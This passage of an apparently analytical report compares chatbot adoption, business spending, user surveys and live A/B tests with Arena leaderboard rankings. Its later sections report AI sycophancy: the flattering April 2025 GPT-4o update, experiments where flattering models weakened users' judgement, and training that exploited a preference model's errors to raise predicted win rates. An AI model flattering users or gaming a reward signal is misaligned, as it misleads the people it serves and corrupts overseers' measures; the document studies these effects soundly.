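The number of paying ChatGPT users has grown faster than the number of users overall. In February 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, over 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. If December's figure of 100 million paying customers includes both individual and business users, the paying share rose from around 7% to around 8%. For at least part of that year, Arena's ten highest-ranked models all came from companies other than OpenAI.

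### Early entry, bundling and defaults

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, five months before Arena collected its first votes, and had 100 million weekly users within a year. Google opened Bard, which later became Gemini, in March 2023, and Anthropic launched Claude's consumer app that July. Many people had therefore chosen a chatbot before they could consult a ranking or compare serious rivals.

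ChatGPT also led among tech workers, who are probably more likely than most people to follow such rankings. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 American tech workers by the research group Rethink Priorities in early 2025, in which 82% used ChatGPT, 29% Gemini and 16% Claude.

Bundling a product with one that people already have can matter even more than an early start. Meta AI, which Meta had put into WhatsApp and Instagram, reached a billion monthly users in May 2025, 20 months after its launch. ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. Meta had moved its assistant to Llama 4 the month before it reached a billion users. The downloadable version of Llama 4 ranked 32nd on Arena, but it is unclear which version the assistant used.

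Google has a similar advantage with Gemini on Android phones. In May 2026 Google claimed 900 million monthly Gemini users, 36% more than Sensor Tower's estimate. Part of the gap may come from people using Gemini inside other Google products, which Sensor Tower's panel doesn't pick up. Grok's user count is also unclear. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, xAI, reported 117 million monthly Grok users as of March 2026 in its stock-market filing, but didn't explain how it counted people who use Grok inside the social network X.

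People who find their default assistant good enough also have little reason to test another, so a 50-point lead on Arena could reflect a real improvement that most users of rival apps never see.

### What companies pay for

Companies have stronger reasons to compare models, because they spend more and often have staff who can test the alternatives. The most current evidence on their spending comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A firm with one subscription therefore counts as much as a firm that spends millions.

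The same definition explains why Ramp's overall figure is lower than those from surveys. Adoption in Ramp's index was 55.9% in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, also reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI that month. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI. Respondents could count free tools, and more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

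Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives Ramp's results for October:

| Paid provider | Share of businesses | Change since September, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI product | 56.8% | +1.0 |
| Anthropic | 44.8% | +1.1 |
| OpenAI | 40.6% | 0 |
| SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok | 6.3% | +2.2 |

At least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, because the two companies' shares add up to 85.4% but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI. Some of them may only have been trying out a second provider, since in the Azure records most companies that used several models sent nearly all their work to one.

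Anthropic, the businesses' first choice, did better in Arena's coding rankings than in its main ranking. In November, Google held the top three places on the text board, while Anthropic led the web-development board and the Coding Index. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so the coding rankings would probably matter more. This is only one match, though, and Ramp's data aren't a fair test of whether Google comes second or third, because a company that gets Gemini as part of its Google office software may never make a separate payment for AI.

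According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. That is about 850 of the 85,000 businesses in the sample, and most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in the top 1% spends $10,200 per employee a month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Total revenue therefore depends heavily on what a small number of engineering teams prefer. This helps explain how Anthropic can lead among businesses even though Emarketer expected only one in twenty American internet users to use its app.

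These buyers put 69.5% of their spending in October into expensive models (Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra), up from 67.7% a month earlier. Cheap models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, so expensive models look much more important when measured by spending. But their high share doesn't prove that buyers follow rankings, because a model that costs twenty times as much per token can take most of a budget even if it does a small part of the work.

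### Changes in company spending

Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's index in May 2026, by 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 poll of 150 technical leaders by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in market share among large companies. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the result needs support from a source without that interest. Ramp's index provides some support, but it shows Anthropic taking the lead almost a year later and counts paying businesses instead of market share.

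OpenAI then recovered some ground over the summer, according to Ramp's data (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Anthropic's own accounts show that its revenue growth slowed in the same period. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). In the third quarter it was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45%.

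Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to model quality. He writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Yet in the first week of September, seven of the top ten models on Arena's text board were versions of Claude, and Opus 4.7 led the coding board. If Mowshowitz is right, customers were losing enthusiasm for models that still won blind votes. But he is a commentator giving his own impression, and he also mentions seasonal effects and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from customers who use Fable. Growth of 45% in three months also doesn't suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers.

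SpaceXAI's growth also fits poorly with the text ranking. The share of businesses paying it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, the largest gain of the three companies, although it had no model in the text board's top ten in early September. Kharazian credits its coding product, a popular agent and its large supply of computing power. One month of growth from a low base is weak evidence against the ranking.

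Begeek's summary of the Ramp data gives three reasons why businesses switch: performance, price and restrictions on how they can use their data. An Arena vote can reflect only performance, and only as far as it shows in the answers. Price can change quickly even when quality doesn't. The average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a month. According to Anthropic's filing, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

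### A survey of satisfaction with seven products

In late 2025, three independent researchers, Awan, Munaf and Noor, asked people directly whether they liked the AI products they used, which user numbers and payments can't show. They posted a questionnaire in technology-focused online communities, mainly on Reddit, and in professional networks, and received 388 responses. Early respondents often wrote in DeepSeek and Mistral under "Other", so the researchers added both to the list of products. Their comparisons between products use only the 237 responses to the revised questionnaire.

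Respondents rated each product they had used in the past six months on a scale from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied). The table's last column is calculated from the researchers' net scores.

| Product | Ratings | Mean | 95% confidence interval | Extremely satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 | 27.3% | 18.7% |
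| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 | 14.3% | 33.3% |

ChatGPT and DeepSeek have the same average rating, but ChatGPT has larger shares of both enthusiasts and dissatisfied users. Only two of the 40 people who rated DeepSeek were dissatisfied. Gemini has about the same share of dissatisfied users as ChatGPT but less than half ChatGPT's share of enthusiasts.

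Satisfaction ratings for the seven products differ by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.012), mostly because Llama's are low. But no single pair differs clearly after correction for the 21 comparisons. The researchers describe the top three as equal in satisfaction, but the data are too imprecise to show that. Claude's interval alone is 0.6 points wide, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between Claude and ChatGPT.

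Nearly 80% of respondents used AI chat products daily, and the largest occupational groups were software developers and students, so they are not typical consumers. Because Arena's voters are probably also technically minded enthusiasts, a difference in audience is less likely to explain any disagreement between the survey and the votes than it would be with a survey of the general public.

### The ratings and the Arena board

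Arena's board still ranked many of the models from that period in November 2026, so it is possible to compare the two. For four of the products, the order depends on which model represents each one:

| Product | Place by satisfaction | A leading model, and its place on Arena among the four | A smaller or standard model, and its place among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | Opus 4.1, thinking: 1 | Sonnet 4: 3 |
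| ChatGPT | 2 | GPT-5 Chat: 3 | GPT-5 Chat: 1 |
| Gemini | 3 | 2.5 Pro: 2 | 2.5 Flash: 2 |
| Llama | 4 | Llama 4 Maverick: 4 | Llama 4 Maverick: 4 |

The rank correlation between satisfaction and Arena is 0.8 with the leading models and 0.4 with the smaller ones. With only four products, a correlation of 0.8 or higher would occur by chance one time in six. The smaller models may be the better match for many respondents, since more than half of the Claude and Gemini users were on free plans. People rated products, so the ratings don't show which models they had in mind, and a ChatGPT user may have used several in six months.

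Llama is last on both measures. This fits developers' usage records, where scores also separate weak models from strong ones better than they rank the strong ones. But most of the Llama users reached it through other companies' apps, so part of their dissatisfaction may have been with those apps.

Blind voters on Arena, HUMAINE and Scale AI's Showdown all liked Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, but people who rated the Gemini product scored it lower than ChatGPT's users scored ChatGPT. The app may explain this, or respondents may mostly have used the weaker Flash model. The difference could also be chance, since the 0.27-point gap between the two products is only about twice its standard error.

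DeepSeek's users were slightly more satisfied than Gemini's, even though DeepSeek V3 0324 ranked 82 places below Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena's November 2026 board. DeepSeek may have moved its app to a newer model by the time of the survey. Its users may also have expected less of it because about 93% of them paid nothing.

The survey is too small to detect the differences that usually separate leading models on Arena. Suppose satisfaction ratings follow a bell curve, and each Arena vote compares the ratings of one random user of each model, with the higher rating winning. A 50-point Arena lead, or 57% of votes, would correspond to about a quarter of a point in satisfaction. The standard error of the difference between Claude and ChatGPT is about 0.18 points, so the survey would miss a gap of that size more often than not. An 18-point Arena lead would correspond to only about a tenth of a point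 in satisfaction, and detecting that with 80% probability would take roughly 1,850 ratings of each product.

Awan and colleagues suggest that future studies follow the same users over time and check whether their satisfaction changes along with Arena scores. This would avoid comparing one product's fans with another's.

### The first chatbot people used

The largest difference in the survey is between two groups of ChatGPT users. The 100 who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who had used another chatbot first rated it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is larger than the one between Claude and Llama.

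Awan and colleagues think that people judge later chatbots against the first one they get used to. Selection may matter just as much. People who started with ChatGPT and disliked it could have stopped using it before the survey, which covered only the past six months. Those who started elsewhere may include people who chose to avoid ChatGPT but still had to use it at work. The researchers treat the result as exploratory. They can't separate these explanations without following people from their first chatbot onwards.

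Whatever its cause, this difference has a large effect on ChatGPT's average, because 72% of ChatGPT's users had started with it, compared with 29% of Claude's and 20% of Gemini's. If only 29% of ChatGPT's users had started with it and each group's rating stayed the same, its average would fall from 3.78 to about 3.21. The other products may have a similar advantage among users who started with them, so this calculation doesn't give a corrected ranking. But it suggests that a product's history can affect its satisfaction rating more than the gaps between the leading models on Arena would.

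Starting with ChatGPT didn't stop people from trying other products. Among 170 respondents with complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two products in six months and 52.9% at least three. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching is easy and that users treat chatbots as interchangeable. But the survey didn't measure how people divided their time, so someone who used ChatGPT every day and Gemini twice would count as a user of both. Claude users who had tried more products tended to be less satisfied with Claude (a correlation of −0.39), which may mean some were still looking for something better.

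### Reasons for choosing and leaving

Respondents also rated how important nine factors had been in choosing each product. ChatGPT's users rated interface design highest, at 4.06 out of 5, and gave answer quality 3.55. The highest-rated factor was word of mouth for DeepSeek, at 4.02, and content policy for Grok, at 3.69. Claude's users gave suitability for their work 3.84 and answer quality 3.80. Arena's blind votes don't measure interface design or word of mouth, the top factors for ChatGPT and DeepSeek. But people don't always know why they chose something, and an interface they use every day may be easier to remember than the quality of hundreds of answers.

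Ratings for particular tasks differ more between models than overall satisfaction does. On technical and analytical tasks, Claude scored 4.00, DeepSeek 3.80, ChatGPT 3.65 and Gemini 3.19. The difference between Claude and Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). On content creation, Gemini scored 3.48, ChatGPT 3.46 and Claude 3.14. A general ranking would not show these differences, just as Arena's text leaderboard does not show Anthropic's lead in coding.

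When the researchers asked 170 people for their biggest frustration, 22% mentioned invented facts, 15% refusals and filtering, 10% forgotten instructions or context, and 9% usage limits. Several of these problems, such as invented facts and forgotten context, are hard to notice in Arena's short battles. Another 8% complained about wordy answers with long introductions and too many lists. Arena's voters tend to reward long answers, so this is some evidence that a style can win votes and still annoy regular users, but only 13 people made this complaint.

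Few respondents had switched their main chatbot. Of the 14 who had moved to Claude, 11 came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had moved to Gemini. ChatGPT had the most users to lose, so this doesn't show that it was especially bad at keeping them.

Price would make some subscribers leave. Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if it cost 25% more:

| Response to a 25% price rise | Share of paying ChatGPT users |
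|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

These are only stated preferences, and it is especially hard to believe that one in seven would give up AI altogether when free versions exist. Paying ChatGPT users also rated their satisfaction with it about the same as free users did, at 3.87 versus 3.72, a difference well within the margin of error.

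## Feedback and experiments inside deployed products

A company that runs a chatbot can give some subscribers a different model and see who leaves, rather than asking them in a survey whether they would. Such experiments are the closest available test of whether people keep using the models whose answers they like.

### How a live test works

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns some users to a new model and others to the current one, then compares the two groups. Because assignment is random and both groups use the same app at the same price, a clear difference in behaviour must come from the model. Differences in OpenRouter's records could have other causes. Users in an A/B test also bring their own tasks, and the company can see whether they return.

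Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta tests the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each group typically gets 10% of the traffic, and Meta compares them over one week on two measures. *Engagement breadth* is the share of periods in that week in which the average user was active. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. For each measure, the result is a percentage lift:

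lift = 100 × (average with the new model / average with the current model − 1)

Depth can mislead because it leaves out people who never engaged. Suppose 100 people spend 20 minutes each with the current model. If they spend the same time with the new model and 25 more people spend 5 minutes each, depth falls by 15% although total use has risen.

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT also cover thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and users' choices between two side-by-side answers, much as in Arena battles. Feedback clicks are rare, however. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI assistant gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to only about 0.1% of its messages.

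Few companies publish such tests, partly because retention, the share of users who are still active after a given time, is slow to measure and requires very large groups. Measuring 30-day retention means keeping each group on one model for 30 days. If 20% of users normally remain, detecting a rise to 20.2% with 80% probability takes about 630,000 people in each group. Only a company with a popular product can run that test, and rivals could learn from the results how well it keeps its customers. Nie and colleagues report increases in use without the underlying levels, and Han and colleagues removed the numbers from one of their charts. Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures.

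None of the published tests described here compares retention with Arena scores for the same models. The tests can show whether other signs of approval, such as reactions and annotators' choices, correlate with retention.

### Do people return to answers they like?

Han and colleagues compared new Meta AI users' reactions to answers on their first day with whether they returned between days 8 and 14. They adjusted for differences such as how many prompts each person had sent. Users who loved a share of answers 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in the share given a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share given a thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

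These effects are small. If 30% of users normally return, someone who loved one first-day answer in ten would have about a 31.6% chance of returning. Part of the link may also reflect the users more than the answers, since people who already enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to click hearts and to come back.

The researchers then trained two versions of the model to attract Love reactions and tested them against a baseline, with at least a million prompts for each. The more strongly trained version got 28% more Love reactions, or about 1,280 per million answers instead of 1,000. It sounded more cheerful, a tone that also does slightly better in Arena votes. But its helpfulness score, estimated by another model, fell by 16%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.7%, because users often give a Love reaction at the end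 of a chat. In some conversations it said goodbye repeatedly.

Even if Love reactions caused people to return, this gain would barely affect retention. The share of answers that received one rose by only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues could predict from a model's answers how its rate of Love reactions would change, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten models, but they warn that retention is much harder to predict.

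Meta's work on AI characters comes closer to Arena's method. Nie and colleagues had annotators repeatedly choose between two answers and trained a Bradley–Terry model to predict those choices. Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the one before it in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, equivalent to a lead of 1 to 17 Arena points. In small live tests of three of these versions, engagement rose each time, though some margins of error included zero. This is weak but direct evidence that even a small lead in preference can coincide with more use.

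After the launch, seven of eight new versions raised engagement. The exception was version 12, which had the best predicted preference on users' conversations. The Bradley–Terry model predicted that it would beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 153 Arena points, but breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

Version 12's 70.7% win rate was a program's prediction, so it doesn't show that people stop using a model they prefer. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the same program predicted that version 12 would win only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the program's mistakes, and they now treat predicted win rates above 65% as a warning. A company that trains a model heavily on Arena votes could likewise end up with a rising score that no longer reflects what its own users want.

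### An early retention experiment

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer test, run in 2023 by the chatbot company Chai Research. The test is mainly of historical interest now, because the model, GPT-J, was tiny by today's standards and the app offered conversations with fictional characters and virtual friends. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and a second model picked one. The researchers trained three versions of this picker to predict different reactions, and compared them with a chatbot that had no picker. They randomly assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days.

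| Reaction the picker predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points and are relative changes. For example, if 10% of the comparison group came back on day 30, the best picker would have raised that to about 13%.

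The picker that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The picker that avoided replies users wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations but retained about twice as many extra people. The model that scores best on a measure taken during one conversation may therefore not be the one people return to.

Users' star ratings were a poor guide to the best replies, since 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars. A system trained to pick four-star replies made conversations only 1.2% longer, which could be due to chance, while one trained to avoid one-star replies made them 8.7% longer. The ratings were more useful for separating bad replies from acceptable ones than for ranking the best, and Arena scores have a similar limitation as a predictor of which models developers use.

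Irvine and colleagues also tested speed on its own. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. This supports Caoui's suggestion that delays put people off, at least for casual chat.

### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of release, although users in its live test had seemed to like it. The company rolled out the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call excessive flattery and agreement by a model *sycophancy*.

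Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small number of users, who responded positively. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. None specifically reported flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI gave the users' response priority over the testers' impressions.

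Training on similar feedback was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

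The episode shows that a live test can miss a serious fault, but it is less clear what it shows about Arena votes. OpenAI collects side-by-side choices in its A/B tests but hasn't published the results for each measure separately, so the positive response may have come mainly from clicks or the amount of use. The update also lasted only a few days, too short to show whether people would have stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it because of how the model behaved, not because of any reported loss of users.

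OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, that a new model wasn't warm enough, after it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. A day later, according to SQ Magazine, it promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. People had described GPT-5 as "abrupt and sharp", and some said they had lost their only friend (*OpenAI brings back GPT-4o after user revolt*). Willison highlighted a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play and didn't need a better coding model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*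 points out that even users without delusions can become strongly attached to a model.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that use of the app had risen since GPT-5's launch (*ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*). This is consistent with the protests, because many people were trying a reasoning model for the first time while a smaller group missed GPT-4o. The increase isn't a fair test of GPT-5, because OpenAI switched everyone to it at once and the launch attracted a lot of publicity.

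Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o daily when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That share understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for people on paid plans, which started at $20 a month (Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*). If the 0.1% refers to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month, it is about 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of OpenAI's 50 million individual subscribers. Fortune estimated only 100,000, based on 100 million daily users.

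None of these accounts gives the two models' Arena ranks in August 2025, so they can't show whether Arena's voters shared the protesters' preference. A single rank for GPT-5 would also have been hard to interpret, because in ChatGPT the name covered several models, and a router chose between them according to the difficulty of the question. Arena ranks such versions separately, so a user who got quick answers from ChatGPT wasn't necessarily using the highest-ranked version.

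The protests also show that replacing a model can disrupt the habits, and in some cases the relationship, that people have built around its character. A vote between two answers can't measure that loss. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a warmer GPT-5, but the company couldn't simply copy the old character into the new model. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer explained that a model's personality changes by chance with each training run.

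### Experiments with flattering answers

Controlled experiments can measure what OpenAI's two episodes left unclear, because researchers can vary flattery while keeping the underlying model the same. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticised what they had done.

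Participants rated the supportive version's answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which used written scenarios.

Immediate ratings and the wish to return therefore moved in the same direction, while the quality of people's judgement probably moved in the opposite direction. But the critical version used for comparison had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Some people may just have disliked being condemned. The researchers also asked participants whether they would return but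 did not measure whether they did.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison and a longer test. It compared a flattering version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides and a challenging one that questioned the user's views. In one experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without labels, and chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

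This is close to an Arena battle with three options, except that the question was about continuing rather than which answer was better. The result suggests that people may choose which model to return to based on how it makes them feel.

In a separate experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as friendships, careers and sleep. Participants found the flattering version more helpful than the neutral one throughout, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. This suggests that the advantage of flattery didn't come mainly from a good first impression.

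Users of the flattering version were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, and flattery had no detectable effect on their general mood. The researchers had chosen topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so the difference between the versions was probably larger than in everyday use.

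Dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups, but this is weak evidence about retention among ordinary users, because participants were paid for their time and got a bonus for finishing.

### Liking, returning and being well served

Someone can like a chatbot's answer and keep using the product even if the answer was bad for them. Suppose a chatbot supports a user's decision to end a friendship. The user may rate the answer highly and come back with the next problem, but whether the advice was good depends on what happens to the user's friendships. Clicks and votes measure the user's first reaction, and retention measures whether they come back, but none of these measures whether the advice helped.

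Heavy use is not good evidence of benefit either. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who talked to chatbots more intensively at the start had 1.95 times the odds of still using them later, but sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Neither result proves that chatbots caused the harm, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use them more. Even so, a company that looked only at retention would count these users as successes.

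This supports the view that votes and retention share a weakness, because both depend on what the user notices. A regular user who never checks an answer can miss a factual error for months, just as Arena's voters missed some. Flattery raised both ratings and the intention to return, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. A strong correlation between Arena scores and retention could therefore mean that the same pleasing fault raises both. Even at Chai, whose business depended on keeping users, researchers wrote in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) that retention may not match what a developer wants to measure. Their alternative was time spent in the app, which has much the same problem.

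Repeated use probably also corrects first impressions. Programmers find out when code doesn't run, and office workers hear about it when a figure in a report is wrong. Llama 4 Maverick's users on OpenRouter soon left, although an experimental version had done well on Arena. Within two days of fully rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI had seen a problem that its smaller test had missed. Several complaints in Awan and colleagues' survey are about faults that become more annoying with repetition, such as forgotten instructions and wordy answers.

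Which view is right probably depends on whether users find out how an answer turned out. In coding they often do, so retention should measure quality better than a quick vote. The two should agree most when voters can run the code before choosing. With personal advice, the consequences may take months to appear and have many causes, and nobody sees what would have happened with different advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of correction for personal advice after three weeks.

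A company could test this by randomly assigning users to two models that Arena's voters rank differently and following them for several months. It could count who returned and also ask users later whether the model's code had worked or whether they regretted following its advice. The main results of the experiments described here don't include such later judgments from users.
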